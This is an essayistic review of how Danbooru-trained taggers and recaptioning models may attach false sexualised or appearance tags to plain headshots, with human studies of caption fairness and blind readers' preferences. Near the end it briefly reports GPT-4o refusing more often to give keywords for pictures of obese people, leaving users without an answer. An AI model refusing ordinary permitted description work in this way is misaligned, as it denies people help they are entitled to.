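*WD ViT Tagger v3* (SmilingWolf) describes one of the popular taggers, which was downloaded about 121,000 times in one month. Its training and validation images both came from Danbooru. At a threshold of 0.2614, the tagger's precision (the share of its tags that are correct) equalled its recall (the share of correct tags that it finds). Its F1 score, which combines the two and would be 1 for a perfect tagger, averaged 0.44 across tags. That average gives rare tags as much weight as common ones, so the tagger may do better on a common tag such as "breasts".

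Some of the apparent errors are probably correct tags that the volunteers left out. *Transfer Learning for Pose Estimation of Illustrated Characters* (2021) excluded Danbooru images with fewer than 12 tags from its training data because they were very likely missing some, and SmilingWolf excluded those with fewer than ten general tags. Even a well-tagged drawing may lack the tag "lipstick" if nobody thought it worth adding. A tagger trained on images with such gaps could learn to ignore ordinary makeup.

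sd-scripts uses a default threshold of 0.35. Suppose a tagger gives the woman in the grey sweater these invented scores: "1girl" 0.96, "sweater" 0.90, "breasts" 0.42, "lipstick" 0.37, "medium breasts" 0.31 and "shiny skin" 0.12. At 0.35, the output includes "breasts" and "lipstick". At 0.2614, it also includes "medium breasts". Raising the threshold to 0.40 would remove "lipstick", which is visible, and keep "breasts", so no single threshold removes only the unsupported tags.

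A threshold that works well on drawings can also fail on headshots because precision depends on what the pictures show. If half the drawings in a set show large breasts, many of the "large breasts" tags will be correct. In neutral headshots, every tag for breast size is unsupported, whatever the threshold.

The training data gives good reason to expect such tags. The vocabulary file lists 410,660 uses of "upper body" but only 32,820 of "portrait" and 27,290 of "close-up", so tight crops of the face are probably scarce. A tagger trained mostly on images of women with their chests in the frame could learn to raise its score for "breasts" whenever it detects a woman.

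*Danbooru2021* also notes that drawings rely more on lines and less on texture than photographs do, and leave out irrelevant detail. An artist draws a highlight on skin to make it look shiny, whereas a camera records every reflection from a lamp. The tagger could therefore tag an ordinary bright forehead as "shiny skin". It could also miss shiny skin, because a photographed reflection may look nothing like a drawn one. The tag "realistic" has only 15,604 uses, so the training data offers little help with either problem.

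The tagger's ratings could also mislead. In the older vocabulary file, 66% of the rated images are "sensitive" and 12% are "general", the mildest rating. A tagger that defaults to the most common rating would label a plain headshot "sensitive", and sd-scripts can add that rating to the caption.

No published study appears to have tested a Danbooru tagger on neutral headshots. Wagner and Cetinic examined the words in shared models without checking them against the training pictures, and Liu and colleagues don't report how accurate DeepDanbooru's tags were. Newer taggers are tested on drawings. The average F1 score of *danbooru-tagger-v1*, which has a vocabulary of 24,000 general tags, rose from 0.44 to 0.57 on Danbooru images when its developer retrained more of the network.

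The missing test would require few resources. An auditor could run several taggers on the 597 Chicago headshots, record the score for every tag about breasts, makeup and skin, and calculate the results at different thresholds. The database bans sending its pictures to language models through a company's API, but this should not be an obstacle because the taggers run on the auditor's own computer.

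### From tags to pictures

Anime generators have been trained on estimated tags since at least 2017, when *Towards the Automatic Anime Characters Creation with Generative Adversarial Networks* used a tagger called Illustration2Vec to estimate 34 properties of untagged drawings. It accepted "smile" and "blush" at any score above 0.25, but always assigned the highest-scoring hair colour. Always choosing an option makes sense for hair colour, but if a developer treated breast size the same way, every headshot would receive a size.

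During training, a generator learns to connect the words in a caption with the picture. If drawings tagged "large breasts" show them, users can ask for them with the same tag. *CLASP* (2026) tested what happens without such a word, using adapters for objects, including a red backpack. When every training caption contained "red", the adapter linked the colour to that word, and a prompt for "a photo of backpack" produced a grey one. Without "red" in the captions, the adapter learned the colour as part of the backpack.

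*Navigating Text-To-Image Customization* (2023) found similar effects. In one case, the tag "Christmas tree" appeared so consistently in the captions of a sculpture that the model associated the sculpture with that tag instead of the intended word. Without any tags, the model also associated the intended word with unrelated things in the training pictures. FaceChain relied on the same principle when it deleted tags for eyes and lips, so that its adapter would reproduce those features even when a prompt didn't mention them.

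False tags are a different case because the pictures don't show what the tags describe. A generator trained on headshots captioned "large breasts" might connect the words with something about the face, or learn very little from them. None of these studies tested false tags about bodies, so their effect on the pictures a generator produces is unknown.

The pictures on CivitAI are heavily sexualised, but it is unclear how much the taggers contribute. Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most downloaded generators the one-word prompts "woman" and "man". Most of the women were nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. Of the models that creators had labelled "woman", 21% were also labelled "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those labelled "man". Creators choose these labels themselves to promote their models, so demand for sexual images of women could produce the same pattern without any tagger.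 Over two years, the share of images that the site's moderation system rated as not suitable for all ages rose from 41% to 80%. Wagner and Cetinic see this as a sign of a self-reinforcing process, but they didn't trace any tag from a caption to a generated picture and back into training.

### Tags rewritten as sentences

Danbooru tags now also reach training data as ordinary prose. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports using a vision-language model to write new captions for about 490 million images, including 11.3 million from Danbooru. For photographs, the model's instructions were to describe people "by visible attributes only". For Danbooru images, the model received the volunteers' tags and rating, and its instructions were to work the tags into natural sentences and to cover anatomy as well as clothing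 and setting. A tag such as "large breasts" could easily become part of a caption.

The researchers used two other models to check the claims in the first 64 words of about 5,000 Danbooru captions. One model judged 5.8% of the claims unsupported by the picture and the other 9.4%, or about one unsupported claim per caption. The rates for an earlier set of captions for the same source were 21.7% and 23.5%. The new captions are more accurate by this measure, but an accurate caption of a sexualised drawing can still contain many sexualised descriptors. The paper has no separate count of body words, and the team released the captions unfiltered, leaving developers to remove sexual content.

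Rewriting also makes the source harder to recognise. Wagner and Cetinic could detect Danbooru's influence partly because "1girl, solo, breasts" doesn't look like a normal sentence. A researcher who finds "a woman with large breasts" in a training caption can't tell from the wording whether the description came from a volunteer's tag, a web page or the model that generated the caption.

*Lens* (2026), a paper on an image generator, includes instructions for rewriting users' prompts. The instructions treat a list of tags as required features of the picture, but forbid beautifying or sexualising people in realistic portraits beyond what is visible and requested. If a user copies a tagger's output into a prompt, a false "large breasts" tag would count as a request, so the rule against sexualising people would not remove it.

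### Removing the tags

A tagger can only return tags in its vocabulary, so its developer could prevent false breast-size tags by removing all breast-size tags from that vocabulary. Users can get the same result without retraining by using sd-scripts to exclude chosen tags from the output. Users must list every relevant tag, because excluding "breasts" and "large breasts" would still leave "flat chest" and "cleavage".

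Removing body-related words from captions can cause a problem if the pictures do show the body. *CLASP* found that a property missing from the captions can become part of what the adapter learns. If that finding carries over to people, deleting "large breasts" from the captions of such pictures could make the adapter draw large breasts by default, even when the prompt doesn't mention them. The evidence comes from only two objects, a backpack and a toy duck. A third test, on a cat, showed no change, but only one of its five captions had contained the word the researchers removed. The problem mostly disappears for headshots, because they don't show the chest.

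Sexual tags also have protective uses. Haidra, a group that provides shared computing power for image generation, uses DeepDanbooru's tags to detect and block abusive images, which a tagger without sexual vocabulary could not do. It therefore seems better to keep the tags in the model and filter them out of captions when the picture shows only a face.

Makeup needs a different solution, because deleting "lipstick" for everyone would equalise the mention rates for women and men at zero but also remove a correct description. A developer who wants to keep the word needs labelled photographs to measure whether the tagger detects visible makeup equally well on women and men.

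## Human studies of who is described how, and what readers want

### How often people judge a headshot

People also comment on looks when they describe plain headshots, and they do so somewhat more for women than for men. For *How Do We Talk About Other People?*, Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues (2019) collected descriptions of the same 597 Chicago headshots that the tagger audits used. They hired 107 workers in India and 116 in the United States, and at least three workers from each country described each face. The researchers asked for ten words or two-word phrases that best described the content of the image.

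About 26% of the descriptions from India and 22% of those from the United States contained at least one judgement, such as "beautiful" or "normal". The table gives the rates for each group of people pictured.

| Person pictured | Workers in India | Workers in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 32% | 23% |
| Black women | 28% | 25% |
| Latina women | 35% | 25% |
| White women | 30% | 27% |
| Asian men | 21% | 21% |
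| Black men | 18% | 16% |
| Latino men | 30% | 20% |
| White men | 23% | 21% |

The rates, weighted by the number of descriptions, are 31% for women and 22% for men in India, and 25% for women and 19% for men in the United States. The researchers compared the eight groups with one another rather than all women with all men. The clearest result was that Black men received judgements significantly less often than each of the four groups of women.

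A single worker was less likely to judge a face than the taggers from Clarifai and Imagga, but more likely than the other four taggers in the 2018 audit. Training collections, however, often pool several people's descriptions of each picture. If six workers each independently had a 24% chance of judging a face, 81% of the faces would receive at least one judgement.

These judgements include "nice" and "normal", so not all of them are compliments, or even about looks. Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) describe the full dataset in *Social B(eye)as*. They count 158 different judgement words from the workers in India and 100 from those in the United States, compared with seven from Clarifai. Clarifai used "sexy" only for women, but the workers' labels for one Asian man include "sexy", "handsome" and "beautiful". The American workers' labels for a woman whom Imagga tagged as "sexy" include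 "pretty girl", "smooth skin" and "makeup free".

The dataset groups makeup under clothing and "fat" under shape, so the published rates don't show how often people mentioned either. But the labels are public, and counting "makeup", "fat" and "oily skin" in them would be quick and would give auditors a human baseline for captions of the same faces.

Asking for ten labels probably encouraged judgements. Most workers started with the person's gender or age, or with something visible, and only 3% of the descriptions from India and 1% of those from the United States began with a judgement. American workers added judgements, personality traits and emotions mainly towards the end of their lists. Someone who has to write a single sentence might therefore leave out judgements such as "pretty".

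White American men used at least one of these three kinds of label in 82% of their descriptions of white women and 48% of their descriptions of white men. White American women did so in 61% and 57%. The gap is much larger for the men, but they described only 286 images, of which perhaps 40 showed white women. The difference between male and female workers in describing white women fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (z = 1.94, against 1.96). The labels also include "happy" and "serious", so the result doesn't show that the men commented more on women's looks.

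### Remarks that nobody asked for

Full sentences leave more room for such remarks. In *Face2Text*, Gatt, Tanti and colleagues (2018) invited volunteers to describe 400 close-up photographs of public figures, half of them women. The team kept the instructions deliberately brief, mainly asking volunteers not to name anyone they recognised, and showed the volunteers example descriptions from a pilot study. They collected 1,400 descriptions from 185 people.

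One volunteer described a woman in a photograph by her blonde hair, round face and long, thin nose. Another called her attractive and added that "she looks pretty seductive with her red lips". A third thought she might be "over groomed". The lipstick may well have been visible, but "seductive" was one volunteer's reaction to it, and others who saw the photograph didn't describe her that way. One volunteer described a man in another photograph with the single word "criminal", while another mentioned his double chin.

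In a sample of the descriptions, Gatt and colleagues found that 85% mentioned physical features, 44% an emotion and 46% something inferred from outside the image. They did not count sexualised remarks or compare women with men, so the examples show only that people make such remarks without being asked. Their check for hate speech, which flagged about 1% of descriptions, was also unlikely to catch "seductive". For a later version, *Face2Text revisited* (2022) replaced the volunteers with hired, thoroughly briefed annotators, partly because the original descriptions were of low quality.

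Men sometimes receive the more subjective description. Otterbacher (2018), in *Social Cues, Social Biases*, asked white American workers to describe photographs of smiling bartenders, firefighters and police officers in uniform. Without further prompting, the workers used strongly subjective words about equally often for women and men. When the page showed three tags presented as popular, "smile", "strong" and "clever", they used more such words for male bartenders and firefighters than for female ones.

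This is the reverse of the pattern for headshots, but the experiment used only one photograph for each combination of job, gender and race, so one man's expression could have affected the result. Subjective words also include praise for character, such as "strong", which may favour men in these jobs. The experiment is better evidence that a few suggested words can change how people describe others. A website that asks people to correct machine-written captions could have the same problem, since "attractive" in the draft might lead them to add similar words.

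### Which description seems fairer

*What Makes an Image Tagger Fair?* (Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2019) found that most people judged human descriptions fairer than machine ones, but not for every face. The researchers used eight of the Chicago headshots. Half showed women and half men, half showed Black people and half white people, and earlier raters had judged half attractive and half average-looking. For each face, 40 participants saw one list of labels from an American worker and one from Clarifai, without being told which was which. They were asked to imagine a dating site that used the labels to search profiles, and to choose the fairer list.

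The researchers had removed all labels for gender and age, because Clarifai often got them wrong. Of the 320 participants, 67% chose the human list, 31% chose Clarifai's and the rest could not tell. But only 28% chose the human list for the attractive white man, and 48% did for the attractive white woman, which is close to an even split in a group of 40.

Clarifai's list for the man included "cute", "fine-looking" and "friendly", while the human list included "angry" and a mention of messy hair. Participants may have preferred the kinder list, especially for a dating site. Each face had only one pair of lists, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a person's race or attractiveness from the effect of these particular words. Barlas and colleagues suggest separating these effects by keeping the lists the same and changing only the photograph.

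Two thirds of the participants mentioned accuracy when explaining their choices, and 43% mentioned whether the labels were objective or subjective. Some thought subjective words were unfair, while others thought them suitable for dating. Of those who chose Clarifai's list, 30% said that a list was polite or offensive, compared with 7% of those who chose the human list. Some objected to the human labels "big lips", "bigger ears" and "shiny skin".

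"Shiny skin" came from the human list for the average-looking Black woman, and 78% of participants still judged that list fairer than Clarifai's. So a majority can accept a description that contains a phrase some people find rude. But the participants were judging labels for a stranger, and the woman herself might have felt differently if a dating site had described her that way.

### What blind and low-vision readers ask for

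Participants in the dating-site experiment could see the photograph, but many readers of alt text cannot. In *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) point out that existing guidelines on image description offer few specifics about describing a person's appearance. They interviewed people who use screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, and who were also Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The interviews covered race, gender and disability, where a wrong guess can misrepresent someone. Wan and colleagues cite this work as one source of the common recommendation to describe visible features instead of guessing at someone's identity.

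Readers also want different details depending on where they find the picture. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) summarises research by Stangl and colleagues in which people with visual impairments wanted some information everywhere, including a person's gender, and other details only on certain sites, such as hair colour on dating sites. A follow-up found that preferences also depended on the reader's goal, and that readers rarely wanted subjective details. *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024) gives an example from the same research. For a picture of a bazaar, readers wanted to know about the bazaar if the picture was in a news story, and about the shirts on sale if it was on a shopping site.

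These preferences are a reason to leave "attractive" out of an ordinary caption, because the word is subjective and seldom serves the reader's goal, but they don't justify leaving out all appearance words. They also conflict with the recommendation not to guess at identity, because gender was one of the things readers wanted to know in every context. A writer who knows the gender a person has stated can include it without guessing, but a captioner usually has only the picture.

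Organisations have settled such conflicts in different ways. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (2021) compares how Facebook's automatic alt text and human-written museum descriptions handle words for race, gender and age. An automatic system needs a policy that works for millions of pictures, while a museum writer can consider each picture separately and can sometimes ask the person in it.

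Mirchandani (2026), in *AI can describe a picture*, reports on a University of Maryland study of Be My AI, an app that describes pictures to blind users. The app often gave long answers instead of the specific information people needed. Long answers also leave more room for remarks about people's looks, so shorter ones could help with both problems.

### Checking one's own face

Some blind people want a machine to comment on their own makeup and skin. Vision Australia (2026), an organisation for blind and low-vision people, describes "AI mirror" apps that give users feedback and advice on their makeup, outfit, hair and face shape. A BBC article reprinted by The Financial Express quotes a 30-year-old user named Edwards, who had been blind for 12 years and had not had an opinion of her own face in that time. "It feels like AI is pretending to be my mirror," she told the BBC. She can ask the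 AI for every detail and a score out of ten.

Most of the blind and low-vision people interviewed for *Before, I Asked My Mom, Now I Ask ChatGPT* (2025) did not use generative AI to check their appearance. They relied on touch, asked friends or family, or used services such as Be My AI and Aira to look for stains on clothing. Aira connects blind people with sighted agents, and one woman recalled that an agent had once warned her that her bra was showing. She would consider an AI tool for such checks if it guaranteed complete privacy and processed faces on her device. Another participant wanted a tool to tell her exactly where a wrinkle or spot was on a dress, and how certain its answer was.

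That last request would also suit descriptions of skin. Someone told "There is a bright patch on your forehead, which could be oil or light from the lamp" can check by touch or under different lighting, whereas "You have oily skin" hides the uncertainty. A score out of ten is harder to check, and the models in the earlier study of attractiveness ratings rated faces more highly than people did. Vision Australia and the BBC article warn that such apps could have negative effects, and say that research on those effects is at an early stage.

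A request from the person in the picture changes what counts as a good description. A woman who asks about her lipstick before an interview has chosen the subject and agreed to be examined, and she can act on the answer. If a company directory adds "wearing lipstick, oily skin" to her headshot, she did not ask for this description and cannot act on it, and her colleagues read it. Evidence that blind people value AI mirrors therefore does not justify putting comments about skin into captions of strangers.

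Dating profiles fall between these cases. The reader has a good reason to ask what the other person looks like, and that person posted the photograph to be looked at. But the person pictured has not asked for an assessment of their skin, so describing their hair and build seems easier to defend than commenting on how oily their skin is.

### Physical details in place of "woman"

Replacing "woman" with visible details avoids stating a guess about gender, but readers may make the same guess from the details. Wan and colleagues tested this with GAPA, their collection of 316 physical descriptions and 14,706 ratings. Participants rated from one to seven how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had a feature. Each participant rated a description for only one of the three, so nobody compared the genders directly.

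Of the descriptions, 53% were significantly tied to one gender, compared with about 5% expected by chance if people saw no differences. For the descriptions that most clearly separated women from men, ratings for non-binary people tended to fall in between.

The figure of 53% depends on how the researchers chose the descriptions. Of these, 170 came from language models, 96 came from six novels, and 50 came from people who looked at pictures and listed the features that made them see someone as a woman, a man or a non-binary person. That last group was bound to contain strong signs of gender. Among those 50, descriptions rated high for women tended to be rated low for men (a correlation of −0.61), but among the descriptions from novels, the two ratings tended to rise together (0.27). A collection of words from real captions could produce a different figure.

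The test also can't prove that the other 47% are neutral, because each description-gender pair had only about 16 ratings. Participants judged what people would say, and their judgments may reflect how common a feature is as well as stereotypes about it.

A captioner's own habits can make a detail even more revealing. Suppose a captioner mentions lipstick in 40% of women's captions and 2% of men's, and a reader starts out thinking that a woman and a man are equally likely. After reading "lipstick", the reader should put the probability of a woman at

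0.40 / (0.40 + 0.02) = 95%

The reader would have learned little more from the word "woman". If the caption doesn't mention lipstick, the probability that the person is a woman falls to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.98), or 38%, so the omission also gives the reader some information.

Replacing "woman" with visible features also adds appearance words. "A woman in a grey sweater" contains none. If a developer bans "woman" and asks for visible features, the caption might become "A person with long brown hair, shaped eyebrows and lipstick, in a grey sweater". That caption has three appearance descriptors, and most readers would probably still infer that the person is a woman. "A person in a grey sweater" avoids both problems but leaves out the person's gender, which many blind readers want to know.

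A developer can't rely on a language model to spot gendered details either. Wan and colleagues asked 16 models the same question, and the models' ratings clustered around the middle of the scale more than people's did. A model that checks captions for neutrality could therefore underestimate how strongly a phrase suggests a gender. Claude Opus 4.6 matched people most closely, with an average correlation of 0.67 with the human ratings.

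### What a caption should say

One position is that a caption should say what is visible. Sighted visitors can see the lipstick in a headshot, so whoever leaves it out of the caption decides for blind readers that it doesn't matter. Anyone with the photograph can also check a caption that follows this rule. There is some evidence that including visible details leaves less room for judgements. In Otterbacher's experiment, strongly subjective words made up 4.6% of descriptions that mentioned physical appearance and 9.6% of those that did not.

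Another position is that captions should not describe a person's body or beauty unless someone asks. Its supporters can point to the finding that readers seldom want subjective details, and to the interests of the person pictured, who usually has no say in the caption. This approach disadvantages readers who want to know more but have no way to ask.

A third position is that everyone should be described by the same rule. Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues apply a version of it when they assume that workers should take the same general approach to every face, whatever the person's race or gender. This position addresses unequal attention, which the other two may not, but it doesn't specify which words are acceptable.

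The table applies each position to the headshot of the woman in the grey sweater, assuming that nobody has asked about her looks.

| Subject | Say what is visible | Leave out unless asked | Same rule for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makeup | "Wearing lipstick" is allowed | No mention | Mention visible makeup on men and women alike, or on neither |
| Body size | No mention of her chest, which is outside the frame | No mention | Mention size for men and women alike, or for neither |
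| Oily skin | "A bright patch on her forehead" at most | No mention | Mention shine on every face that has it, or on none |

The visibility rule allows a caption to mention a woman's visible makeup, but that doesn't make it worth mentioning, since her eyebrows, ears and neckline are visible too. A captioner could follow the rule and still use its few words on women's lipstick and men's jobs. Applying the same rule to everyone helps, but captions would still mention makeup more often for women, because more women than men visibly wear it. To balance that, a developer could have the captioner mention men's beards and haircuts as readily, or leave out all such grooming. Leaving it out is simpler for a staff directory but would make little sense for a makeup tutorial, where lipstick is the subject of the picture.

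Body size is the hardest case for the visibility rule. The rule correctly excludes "busty" from a headshot, but the word might be accurate for a full-length photograph, and the rule would then allow it even in a staff directory. The same-rule position doesn't prevent this, since a captioner that commented on everyone's chest would satisfy it. Only the second position rules the comment out. But developers would have to apply that position to words, not to people. GPT-4o refused more often to give keywords for obese people, which left users with no answer when it could have described the rest of the picture.

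For skin, the visibility rule replaces "oily" with a more accurate description of how the skin reflects light. This may not be much kinder, because some participants in the dating-site experiment objected to "shiny skin", which also describes only what is visible. Few readers would miss this detail if the caption of an ordinary headshot left it out. But someone checking her own face before a video call might want it, and a ban on all skin words would keep it from her.

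The three positions work best in combination. Leaving out body and beauty is the most sensible default for a plain headshot, because it protects the person pictured and most readers lose little. When someone asks about these details, the answer should describe only what is visible and state any uncertainty, and the developer should check that such answers treat women and men alike.

Deciding what counts as asking is then difficult. A reader of a dating profile has arguably asked about hair colour by opening the page, and a shopper on a cosmetics site has asked about lipstick. An app that answers questions can start with a short caption and let the reader ask for more. Ordinary alt text can't do this, so its writer has to judge from the page what readers want to know.
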